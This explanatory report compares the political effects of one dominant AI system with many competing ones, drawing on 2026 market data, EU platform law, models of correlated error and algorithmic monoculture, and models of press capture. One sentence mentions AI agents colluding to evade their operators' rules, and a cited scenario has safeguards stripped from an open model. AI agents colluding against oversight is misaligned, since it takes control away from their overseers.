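# Political effects of a single dominant AI system versus many competing ones

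## One AI system or many: what is being compared

More than a billion people use AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. They ask about health, money and work, and increasingly about the news. Businesses and public agencies also build the underlying models into their own software. Most people and institutions in a society might rely on a dominant AI system, meaning one system or one owner's family of systems. Or they might have a plural ecosystem, in which several AI systems with different owners compete and users can switch between them.

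A single dominant AI system and many competing ones are two ends of a scale, and real societies fall somewhere between. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a more extreme case than a dominant AI system, which he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The choice between one system and many has political consequences even when power is far less concentrated than that.

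### Four levels of counting

Whether a society has one AI system or many depends on what one counts. The obvious things to count are models, the trained programs that produce the answers, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT. But one company may own several models and can change how all of them treat a subject, so the number of owners also matters. Owners buy chips from the same maker, rent computers from the same cloud companies and train their models on much of the same text. Every owner is also subject to a government that can fine it or order it to change a product.

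Each level has its own political risk. A flaw in a model reaches everyone who uses it, while an owner's bias reaches the users of all that owner's models. An outage at a cloud company can stop several rivals at once. A government that wants to suppress a story needs authority over the owners, however many models they run.

How plural AI in Europe looks depends on the level being compared, since many companies sell AI products there but few governments have authority over what those products run on. In *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) write that Europe has its own AI companies, but money still flows to American AI labs and to the largest cloud companies behind them, which both supply the European firms and compete with them. The German translation company DeepL has partnered with Amazon's cloud division, and the American chipmaker Nvidia has bought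 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. A year earlier, the Dutch research organisation SOMO had raised a similar concern, urging competition authorities to investigate cloud contracts and make sure that customers can change providers (Euronews, 2025). A French business that switches from one European AI product to another may still depend on the same American model and the same data center, with the same government holding authority over them.

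The number of applications on sale is a poor guide to the number of competing AI systems, because many applications can be built on the same model. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a Vanderbilt University report, treats the large models as platforms. Their developers sell access to other firms, which build applications on the models, but also sell applications of their own, so they have reason to favour their own products over their customers'. The report recommends a neutrality rule like the one the legal scholar Tim Wu proposed for broadband providers in 2003.

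### Four effects on politics

Error correlation is the degree to which two systems are wrong about the same cases, beyond what chance and their accuracy would produce. Suppose two assistants each answer 90% of questions about voting rules correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both fail on about 1% of questions, and a voter who compares them will usually notice a conflict when one is wrong. If they make identical mistakes, both fail on 10% and the comparison is useless. Shared error matters politically because elections, courts and the press all depend on people noticing each other's mistakes. Biologists and security engineers call a population a monoculture when its members are so alike that one fault affects nearly all of them. In a polyculture, the members differ enough to fail in different ways. Competing AI systems can still form a monoculture if their models closely resemble one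 another.

Capture means that a government, owner or other interest controls an information source or institution that ought to report on or check that interest's conduct. Voters cannot hold a government to account with information that the government controls. A company that depends on public contracts may soften its product's answers without being ordered to, so capture can happen without a coup or a censor's office.

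Social trust is the belief that most people can be trusted. It differs from trust in institutions and from trust in AI, since someone may rely on an AI assistant for everything and still think their neighbours are dishonest. It matters to politics because people who expect others to cheat have less reason to pay taxes, compromise or accept losing an election. AI's effect on social trust is hard to predict. One system might give citizens a common set of facts, or it might leave those who distrust its owner without an alternative. Several competing systems might each tell their users what they like to hear.

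Coordination is how well developers, states and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf) act together when each would do worse alone. The clearest example of its political importance is safety limits, which hold only if rivals keep to them. A lone developer has no rivals to reach an agreement with, but the states around it still have rivals of their own. Coordination can also be unwelcome, as when agents help one another evade their operators' rules.

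### The market at the end of 2026

The most capable public models come from a few American frontier developers, meaning companies or state projects that train the most capable models of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close to one another in capability, so no developer dominates by that measure. The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them, are Chinese and trail by some months. Whether any developer dominates in usage depends on how usage is measured.

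Three recent counts cover consumer use. The market research firm Sensor Tower counts monthly users, as reported in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Another firm, Graphite, estimates sessions, or visits to a chatbot's website or app, as reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Loupia (2026), in *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA*, measures each assistant's share of the visitors that AI assistants send to websites.

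Two sources cover businesses. In *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, Menlo Ventures (2026) estimates what companies spend on access to models through programming interfaces (APIs), which let them build a model into their own software. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which ranks first in its estimates. Ramp is a more neutral source. It handles business spending and can see which AI providers its American customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives Ramp's figures for October.

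| Measure | Period | Shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of AI assistants | End of May 2026 | ChatGPT 46.4%, Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3% | Tech Newsday |
| Web and app sessions, six chatbots | September 2026 | ChatGPT over 81%, every rival under 10% | EconoTimes |
| Visits that AI assistants send to websites | August 2026 | ChatGPT 95%, Gemini under 3% | Loupia |
| Business spending on model APIs | 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | Menlo Ventures |
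| Businesses on Ramp that pay each provider | October 2026 | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% | Kharazian |

ChatGPT has less than half of the users but more than four fifths of the sessions. Part of the gap probably comes from people who open Gemini occasionally and ChatGPT many times a day. People who use two assistants also seem to be counted twice in the user figures. The result changes again when use is measured by time. ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek together accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in early 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

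The most useful figure for judging political effects would be attention share, the share of a voter's political information that comes from one source, averaged over all voters. None of these counts measures it, because a session may have nothing to do with politics and voters also get information from television, newspapers and friends. Sessions and time are still probably better proxies than monthly users, which include anyone who opened the app once that month. By sessions, the consumer market already looks rather like one dominant system.

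The business market looks different. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of API spending in 2025 and 95% in 2026, according to Menlo. Spending is becoming more concentrated, but many businesses buy from more than one supplier. In October, 56.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for some AI product, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, or half of those that paid for AI. These firms have a second supplier in place if the first one fails or misbehaves.

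The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis added Ramp's series to its public database in October. Its *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that the data leave out free tools such as Gemini, AI features inside other software, and how heavily a firm uses what it pays for. Google's position is therefore almost certainly stronger than Ramp's data suggest.

### Forces for and against concentration

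The basic economic force toward concentration is the cost of training. A developer pays to train a frontier model once, and serving each additional customer costs little by comparison. The developer with the most customers can therefore spread the training cost most widely and afford the next, larger model. Menlo Ventures puts business spending on deployed AI at $177 billion by September 2026, with $1.70 of revenue for every dollar spent on training. Those figures imply roughly $100 billion in training spending, and very few organisations can afford a share of it.

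Firms that are already large have other advantages too. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), adapted from an address to the European Parliament, argues that the big technology firms grew by controlling computing power, data and distribution, and now use the same three to control AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for European policymakers, identifies model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners as the likely centres of power along the supply chain.

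Several forces work against dominance by one system. Leaving a chatbot is easy, and people do it for political reasons. The American Bazaar (2026) reported a surge of users uninstalling ChatGPT when OpenAI signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. Market shares also change quickly. According to Menlo, Google's share of API spending fell from 21% to 9% in one year. Kharazian found that the average price of a given amount of model input and output fell 21% in one month, and expects SpaceXAI to turn the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic into a three-way race.

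Open-weight models limit what the owner of a closed model can demand, because customers can always switch to a somewhat weaker model that nobody can withdraw. In Menlo's data, open-source models account for 19% of business usage but only 4% of spending, so spending figures greatly understate their use. The Centre for Future Generations regards open models as a protection against concentrated power, but they also carry risks. In one of its scenarios, a research group removes the safeguards from an open model, and automated hacking then overwhelms smaller companies and local governments.

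### Personal agents as the next monopoly

The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopoly, argues in *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) that easy switching is the weak point in this account. Colville (2026) sets out the argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for consumers. Each company hopes its agent will become the single interface through which people shop, book travel, read the news, deal with public services and write to their friends.

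A company that won that position could charge merchants for access to customers, favour its partners and set each person's prices using what it knows about them. It would also choose which news people receive and how the agent presents it. Colville's most distinctive claim is that the political power would go beyond information. If people reach essential services through an agent, its owner, or a state with influence over that owner, can threaten to obstruct their access.

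Colville accepts that competition would moderate these abuses as long as users could leave, but they may not be able to. An agent becomes useful by connecting to a person's other accounts, and a few companies already own those accounts. Colville lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that are linked to each company's assistant. Even to move a meeting, an assistant may have to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply (Bologa, 2026, *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*). A rival assistant without access to the calendar cannot move the meeting.

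The usage figures give this argument mixed support. Google has far more products than OpenAI, yet Gemini has under a tenth of chatbot sessions, and OpenAI leads without owning a major phone operating system or email service. But The American Bazaar attributes much of Gemini's recent growth in users to its integration with Google's other tools, which is the mechanism Colville describes. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, from a law and economics centre that is usually sceptical of new competition rules, concedes that incumbents hold key inputs but sees lively competition and new entrants among the products built on them. Consumer agents are only months old, so Colville's argument is a forecast, and chatbot habits may be weak evidence for or against it.

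Law may partly determine whether one AI system dominates or many compete. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on dominant platforms, the European Commission ordered Google on July 16, 2026 to give rival AI services access to Android features that Google's own services use. Bologa supports opening phones to rival assistants but warns that each one gives another company access to private messages and the power to act on them. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, a paper from Tilburg University, separates the risk that the owner of an operating system shuts out other companies' agents from the risk that an agent itself becomes the gatekeeper. The DMA already has tools against the first risk, including a right to uninstall a preinstalled agent and equal access to a phone's features. It does not list AI models themselves among the services it covers, a gap the paper considers acceptable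 in the present market.

### Why the question needs several kinds of evidence

Expert opinion does not settle which arrangement is safer. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, in which the experts could see each other's reasons and revise their ratings. The five risks they rated most severe include one that comes from competition and one that comes from concentration. The first is "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race and release unsafe systems. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. The second is "power centralization". When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical countermeasures, of the two, only power centralization stayed above a 10%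 chance of catastrophe. They apparently think a race is easier to control than a concentration of power, but these estimates are averaged beliefs, with no record to check them against.

No such record exists because no society has yet lived under a dominant AI system. Researchers have only indirect evidence. They can use mathematical models to work out exactly when shared errors or capture become more likely, given assumptions that may not hold. Histories of uniform crops and software, and of newspapers and television stations that changed owners, cover real damage and real elections, but they involve different technologies. Tests on current AI models and experiments with their users involve the right technology but last only days or weeks, while the political effects in question could take years. Recorded incidents show what companies, governments and agents have done under actual pressure,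 in a market that still has several competitors. Researchers have only arguments about what would happen if one project pulled far ahead of the rest.

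## Mathematical models of shared error

Suppose ten public agencies assess the same people for disability support. Each scores a claimant's need from 0 to 100, with some error. A review board that averages the ten scores will usually get closer to the truth than a single agency, but how much closer depends on how similar the agencies' errors are.

### What another opinion is worth

Call the number of agencies n, and the variance of each agency's error σ². Variance is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean. The correlation ρ between any two agencies' errors is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The variance of the average error is then

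σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the n errors, which contains σ² once for each agency and ρσ² once for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Averaging divides the sum by n, which divides its variance by n². As agencies are added, only the second term in the brackets shrinks.

With ρ = 0.6, ten agencies reduce the variance only to 0.64σ², since 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64. A thousand agencies would reduce it to just over 0.60σ², while ten with unrelated errors would reduce it to 0.10σ². The table assumes that a single agency's error has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 points.

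| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average of ten | Standard deviation of the average | Equivalent number of independent agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10σ² | 3.2 points | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.28σ² | 5.3 points | 3.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.64σ² | 8.0 points | 1.6 |
| 1 | σ² | 10 points | 1 |

The last column is n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], which cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of agencies is equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this measure to language models and finds that nine of them provide about as much information as two independent votes.

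Shared error also makes people too confident. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that anyone who treats correlated votes as independent understates the variance of the average vote by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For the ten agencies, that factor is 6.4. A minister who defends a refusal by saying that ten agencies agreed therefore has much weaker evidence than ten independent judgments would provide.

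For yes-or-no decisions, the most important measure is how often every system fails the same person. If two agencies each wrongly refuse 10% of eligible claimants, both refuse 1% of them when the errors are independent and 6.4% when the errors have a correlation of 0.6. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies this joint failure for any number of models. The chance that all the models fail a given person shrinks exponentially with the number of models if each learns from its own independent data, but it may not if they share data. Suppose one claimant in 1,000 has a particular illness. A random sample of 1,000 past cases has a 37% chance of including nobody with that illness, in which case every model trained on the sample may refuse the same eligible people.

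### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

The variance formula takes the number of systems as given, but organisations choose which system to use. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) ask whether sensible individual choices lead to a good overall result. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms but that neither can see. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm. If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available.

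The firm that hires first should use the more accurate ranking. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, but if the second firm uses its own evaluators, it gets their first choice unless the other firm has already hired that person. Under several standard assumptions about ranking errors, this makes an independent ranking better for the second firm than an equally accurate shared one. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm will therefore use it too only if the algorithm is more accurate than the firm's own evaluators by some margin.

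Suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or its own human evaluators. That firm would do better if its rival went back to human evaluators, who are less accurate and more often leave a good candidate behind. So both firms would gain if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does. Yet the two firms together still hire worse people, on average, than they would with their own evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow all traffic when every driver picks the fastest route.

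The loss from sharing an algorithm is real but seems to be small. In one example with three candidates, it is about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets an average value of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. If the algorithm is much better than the human evaluators, everyone gains by sharing it. Under one common model of ranking errors, independence has no value.

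*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that firms making their own choices always achieve at least half of the best possible total value, however many firms and rankings there are. This guarantee requires that every ranking be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. It weakens as the rankings become biased, and if the right order may be only half as likely as the wrong one, the best total could be up to five times what the firms achieve. With arbitrarily bad rankings, the possible loss grows with the number of firms.

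Firms can also recover some of the loss by taking each other's behaviour into account when they use the shared ranking. If they all interview the same top-scoring people, they compete for a few candidates and overlook the rest. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, find that anticipating other firms' choices can greatly improve total welfare.

### The wisdom of a large market

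Independent errors matter much more when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many applicants, a fixed number of places and firms that all want the best people. Each firm's estimate of an applicant is the applicant's true value plus a random error. Under monoculture, all firms make the same error about a given applicant, while under polyculture each firm makes its own. Firms make offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoff settles at the level that exactly fills the places.

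An applicant with many independent scores needs only one above the cutoff, so their highest score decides whether they get a place. Peng and Garg illustrate this with Alice, who is slightly better than Bob. Bob has a 25% chance of beating her on a single score, but the chance that his highest score beats hers falls towards zero as the number of scores grows. With enough firms, almost everyone who gets a place is among the best applicants, even though each firm judges badly and they share no information. Under monoculture, adding firms doesn't improve selection because they all use the same score.

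This result depends on extreme errors being rare. When the error distribution has a long tail, meaning very wrong scores are fairly common, applicants' highest scores mostly reflect luck. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, show that in that case a large market fills its places at random.

The result also depends on the firms' errors being independent. Suppose each error has a part that all firms share and a part unique to each firm. A large market can filter out the unique part, but the shared part remains, as ρσ² does in the variance formula. Competing models trained on much of the same text would therefore provide only some of the benefit that Peng and Garg describe.

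Monoculture has advantages for applicants in this model. Anyone who gets one offer gets them all, so every successful applicant goes to their first choice. Sending more applications doesn't improve an applicant's chance of an offer, whereas under polyculture each one is another chance at a lucky score. This difference matters for fairness when applications cost money, because richer applicants can send more of them.

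### Does a shared algorithm exclude the same people everywhere?

The best-known objection to monoculture is that when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or algorithms with shared components, they may all get the same people wrong, so that those people fail everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Picking on the Same Person*. They measure the effect by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share who would if the decisions were independent. If 5% of applicants fail everywhere and 1% would under independent decisions, the measure is 5.

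In one set of experiments, models trained on the same records were generally more likely to fail the same people than models trained on different records from the same source, though their overall accuracy was almost the same. Building on a shared foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had mixed effects. In one set of image tasks, errors overlapped more among models trained from scratch than among models built on a shared foundation model.

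Real hiring data point the same way. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers that all used screening algorithms from one company, pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed all ten screens. If the screens had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, only about one person in 6,000 would have failed all ten. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of failing every screen below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the screens had been independent. But nobody in the simulation failed all of the company's models, so applying more widely would have helped.

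Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that failing a screen matters mainly if it leaves someone without a job. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will go without one however many algorithms the employers use. Even under monoculture, a candidate rejected by one firm may be hired by another, because the next firm chooses from a smaller pool.

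In one example, two firms each hire one person from three candidates, A, B and C. If both firms use the same algorithm, C misses out only when it ranks C last, which happens in 2 of the 6 possible rankings.

With two separate algorithms there are 36 pairs of rankings. C misses out if Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 prefers B to C. Firm 1 puts A first in two of its rankings and Firm 2 puts B above C in three, which makes six pairs. Another six pairs have Firm 1 hiring B and Firm 2 preferring A to C. C therefore misses out in 12 of 36 pairs, or one third, the same chance as before. With separate algorithms, C can come last on one list and still be hired by the other firm, but C can also come second on both lists and have no job.

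Monoculture can still change who misses out. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, a single shared algorithm will certainly shut a group out, while several algorithms with different biases may leave each group some jobs. If no algorithm is that biased, polyculture is riskier, because an unlucky combination of rankings can shut a group out. Hedden and Raghavan see no obvious reason to think either assumption is more realistic. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm makes all the decisions.

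Their reply works well for jobs, and Bommasani, Creel and colleagues had already conceded that someone must be rejected everywhere when candidates outnumber positions. It is much weaker for many government decisions.

### Decisions without a fixed number of places

Hedden and Raghavan accept that the number of people excluded can change if a firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. They consider this unrealistic for hiring, because it assumes that polyculture creates more jobs. But many welfare programmes do work this way, since everyone who meets the legal conditions is entitled to support.

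Suppose ten agencies each run a different benefit and wrongly refuse 10% of eligible people. People eligible for all ten will lose one benefit on average, whether or not the agencies share a system. If the agencies share a system that makes the same error everywhere, 10% of these claimants lose all ten benefits and the rest lose none. If the agencies use independent systems, about 65% lose at least one benefit but practically nobody loses all ten. Losing every source of support at once is presumably far worse than losing one.

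Asylum has no fixed number of places if the law protects everyone who meets its definition of a refugee. A wrongly refused applicant depends on an appeal, which is of little use if the tribunal relies on the system that made the mistake. Moderators of online speech also have no fixed number of posts to approve. A post that one platform wrongly removes can still appear on another, unless both use the same model to decide what breaks their rules.

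Credit is a harder case. Hedden and Raghavan treat the amount of money available to lend as roughly fixed, so that refusing one borrower frees money for another. This assumption seems less plausible when lenders refuse everyone above a certain estimated risk. If a shared model overestimates the risk of many borrowers, lenders may lend less overall.

Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. They expect competition to prevent this, because nobody would watch the later ceremonies if the winner were always the same. Public agencies have no such reason to differ, and governments often want them to be consistent.

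### Building one system out of many

Polyculture's advantage in accuracy comes from having more information, and a single system could in principle use all of it. Hedden and Raghavan use the term "ensemble" for one algorithm that combines the scores of many, for example by averaging them. An ensemble can always match the separate algorithms by simulating them and copying the result. It may do better, because a market uses only part of the available information in each decision.

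In simulations with 1,000 candidates, an ensemble of models hired the best people, separate algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last. This weakens the case for having many owners, since accuracy seems to require many sources of information rather than many competing systems. The variance formula still applies to ensembles, so combining ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 reduces variance only as much as combining about 1.6 independent models.

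Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles are practical. One firm may use a personality test and another may look at candidates' social media, and a central developer may not find it worthwhile to collect both. To reproduce the judgement of many hiring managers, it would have to ask all of them about every candidate, which would remove the reason for having an algorithm. They expect competition to help, since a firm will profit from finding good candidates whom the shared system overlooks. This seems less likely to work for a government service with no competitors.

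### Learning from experiments

Hedden and Raghavan are more convinced by another objection, that users of a single system may stop trying alternatives too soon. Suppose cities ask one AI system which of two drug treatment programmes to adopt, and it always recommends the one with the better record so far. If the better programme has a few bad results early on, every city will choose the other one, and no new evidence will correct the mistake. If the cities use several systems that learn from separate records, at least one of them will probably keep using the better programme.

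Hedden and Raghavan prove that, when two options have unknown success rates, separate groups that don't share results are more likely over a long enough period to produce the evidence that identifies the better option than groups that do. But each separate group learns from fewer results.

A single system can avoid the problem by deliberately testing options that look slightly worse, as Google and Netflix do. It also helps if some users ignore the recommendations. In hiring, firms can't all employ the same person, so some have to try less obvious candidates. When Hedden and Raghavan simulated this, separate systems still did better than an ordinary shared one, but an ensemble that pooled everyone's initial information led to much better hires than either. The danger seems greater in public policy, because every city can adopt the same programme.

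### What the models leave out

In most of these models, errors occur at random and nobody causes them on purpose. Kleinberg and Raghavan set aside sudden shocks, such as a disease that wipes out a uniform crop, to show that monoculture can do harm even in normal conditions. An adversary is worse than a random shock because someone who wants to fool a system searches for the inputs on which it fails, and if ten agencies use the same system, one successful search is enough to fool them all. Correlations measured on ordinary cases could therefore make a group of similar systems look safer than it is. The closest thing to an adversary in these models is an applicant who games the test. Hedden and Raghavan note that gaming is most rewarding when there is only one evaluation to target, although an ensemble would make it harder.

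Every model here also leaves out politics by assuming that candidates have a true value and that better decisions get closer to it. Hedden and Raghavan call this an idealisation even for hiring. People who disagree about how much support a disabled person deserves may not be making errors at all, in which case averaging their views is a political compromise rather than a way of finding the truth.

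Deliberate bias is the most serious omission. Peng and Garg say that their results do not address how monoculture might spread racial or socioeconomic bias. The variance formula leaves out any bias that pushes all the errors in one direction. If every agency's score is too low by an amount b, the average squared error of their combined score is

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

and adding agencies does nothing to b². Suppose an owner makes a system score every claimant 10 points too low. Averaging ten agencies that use it leaves the full 10 points in place, even if their other errors are completely independent. Agencies whose systems have different owners may have biases that partly cancel out. An ensemble offers no such protection if one owner controls it, because that owner decides how much weight each component gets.

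## Mathematical models of capture

The owner of a dominant AI system can bias every answer it gives. A government that wants the same bias from several competing systems has to win over each owner. Economists who study the press have worked out what that costs, and the standard model is in Besley and Prat's *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006). It describes newspapers and television stations, so some of its assumptions may not hold for AI.

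### The price of silence

In the model, an incumbent politician is up for re-election. If she is corrupt, the press may get proof of it, in which case all n outlets get the same proof at the same time. They can print it or suppress it, but they can't invent news. One printed story is enough to inform every voter, and the outlets that print it share its commercial value equally. Before they decide, the incumbent makes each outlet a private offer in return for silence.

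Suppose there are four outlets, and those that print the story split $2 million equally. Silencing three outlets is useless if the fourth one prints, so the incumbent makes offers only when she can afford all four. An outlet that receives an offer can infer that its rivals are taking the money, and that it would have the whole story to itself if it refused. She therefore has to pay each outlet the full $2 million, not the $500,000 it would earn if all four printed. Silence costs her $8 million, four times what the story would earn the whole industry.

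Let v be the value of the story, and let τ be what it costs the incumbent to give an outlet one dollar's worth of benefit. If staying in office is worth r to her, she silences the press when

nτv ≤ r

The table shows the total price for a $2 million story.

| Number of outlets | Price if τ = 1 | Price if τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $4 million |
| 3 | $6 million | $12 million |
| 4 | $8 million | $16 million |
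| 7 | $14 million | $28 million |
| 8 | $16 million | $32 million |

If office is worth $15 million to her, she can silence up to seven outlets when τ is 1, but only three when τ is 2.

The value of τ depends largely on who owns the outlets. The payments can be bribes, as in Peru under Alberto Fujimori, or policies that help an owner's other businesses. For example, the Fiat group, which controlled two of Italy's three leading newspapers until 2003, would benefit as a car maker from limits on car imports. Besley and Prat expect state-owned outlets to be the cheapest to influence and outlets with many small shareholders to be the most expensive.

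Capture keeps bad politicians in office. Suppose half of all incumbents are corrupt and the press finds proof against 60% of them. Voters with a free press then remove 30% of incumbents, while voters with a captured press remove none.

High entry costs make capture easier because they leave fewer outlets to pay off. This is discouraging for AI because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. However, Besley and Prat note that outlets may also slant the news because readers want their beliefs confirmed or because reporters have their own ideology, and in those cases more outlets can mean more bias.

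### When more outlets make silence cheaper

Competition can also make bribery easier. *The Price of Silence* (Trombetta and Rossignoli, 2020) keeps most of the bribery model but drops the assumption that one printed story reaches every voter. Some voters look for political news and find the story wherever it appears. The rest read one outlet for sport or gossip, and learn of the scandal only if that outlet prints it.

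The incumbent needs to keep only half of the voters uninformed, so once there are enough outlets she can let a few of them publish. This weakens the bargaining position of the others, because an outlet that refuses her money would not be the only one printing the story.

Under Trombetta and Rossignoli's formula, if 40% of voters look for political news and an outlet's profit grows with the square of its audience, silencing a press of five outlets costs the incumbent twice as much as silencing a press of one. Adding a sixth outlet lowers the cost to less than two thirds of the single-outlet cost, because the incumbent can then leave one outlet free. An incumbent with the right budget could capture a press of three or six outlets, but not one of four or five.

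As the number of outlets grows further, the price falls towards zero only if profit rises faster than audience. If profit is proportional to audience, the price levels off. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that dozens of small AI assistants would protect voters who never ask them about politics.

### Attention share and media power

In *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Andrea Prat calculates a news source's attention share by dividing the time each voter spends on it by that voter's total time on news, then averaging over all voters. Counting outlets, by contrast, gives a national broadcaster and a village newspaper equal weight.

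His example is a country of 20 million citizens with two television channels, TV1 and TV2. Each citizen spends one hour a week on every source they use.

| Citizens | Their news sources | Attention to TV1 | Attention to TV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | TV1 only | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million | TV2 and a newspaper | 0% | 50% |
| 5 million | TV2, another newspaper and two online sources | 0% | 25% |
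| All 20 million | | 50% | 18.75% |

TV1 and TV2 each have 10 million viewers, so their ratings would be equal. But half the population hears only TV1, while everyone who watches TV2 can check it against another source. If TV1 bought one of the online sources, which has an attention share of 6.25%, the merged company would have 56.25%. Regulators would probably approve the deal in an ordinary competition review, because television channels and websites hardly compete on price.

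Prat (2015), in *Media Power*, uses attention share to calculate the largest effect one media owner could have on an election. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how good candidate B is compared with candidate A, and informed voters would prefer B whenever q is above ½. Each news item favours B with probability q. In the simplest version, each voter remembers one item and votes for the candidate it favours, so with honest reporting B's share of the vote is q.

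Now suppose an owner with attention share a reports only items that favour A. A voter's one item comes from an honest source with probability 1 − a, so B's vote share falls to (1 − a)q. The owner can hold B to half the vote or less as long as q is no higher than 1/[2(1 − a)]. With honest reporting, a candidate of exactly that quality would have won by a margin of 2q − 1, which equals a/(1 − a). The margin cannot exceed 1, so the index is

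power = min(1, a/(1 − a))

TV2's index is 0.1875/0.8125, or 23%, so it could defeat a candidate who would otherwise have won by almost 23 percentage points. TV1's index is 100%, so it could deny any candidate a majority.

News Corp, which then owned Fox News and the Wall Street Journal, had the highest score in American data for 2012, at 22%. Prat explains in *Can we measure media power?* that an owner with this score could move 11% of the votes, enough to turn a 61–39 defeat into a narrow win. He stresses that the index measures potential rather than actual influence. It assumes that the owner cares only about the election, and that voters believe what they hear and never switch to another source.

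More realistic assumptions give much lower figures. When Prat adjusts the model to match one estimate of Fox News's effect on American voting, it implies that about 91.5% of voters are immune to slant. With that share in the example, TV1's index would fall from 100% to about 4%.

### Misleading people who know the owner's bias

*Media Mergers and Media Bias with Rational Consumers* (Anderson and McLaren, 2009) models how newspaper owners can mislead even voters who know exactly what each owner wants. Owners can't print anything false, but they can withhold what they know. When a newspaper prints nothing, voters can't tell whether its owner is withholding information or has none to report.

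Suppose a new benefit programme has a quality between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Voters want to keep the programme if its quality is above 30, but the owner of the only newspaper wants to keep it regardless. Half the time, the newspaper finds proof of the programme's quality. The owner prints any result of 30 or higher and hides the rest.

Out of 100 such cases, readers see no report in 65. In 50 of these the newspaper found nothing, and the average quality is 50. In the other 15 the owner is hiding a bad result, and the average quality is 15. Readers who reason correctly therefore expect a quality of about 42 when they see no report. Because this is above 30, they vote to keep the programme, even in the 15 cases where the newspaper knows it is failing.

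Voters' suspicion limits how far the owner can mislead them. If voters want a quality of at least 45, the owner has more bad results to hide, and the expected quality after silence is about 41. Voters now scrap the programme whenever the newspaper prints nothing, even when it has nothing to report. Without a newspaper, they would have expected a quality of 50 and kept the programme. An owner whose views differ moderately from the public's can therefore be worse off with a monopoly than with a rival.

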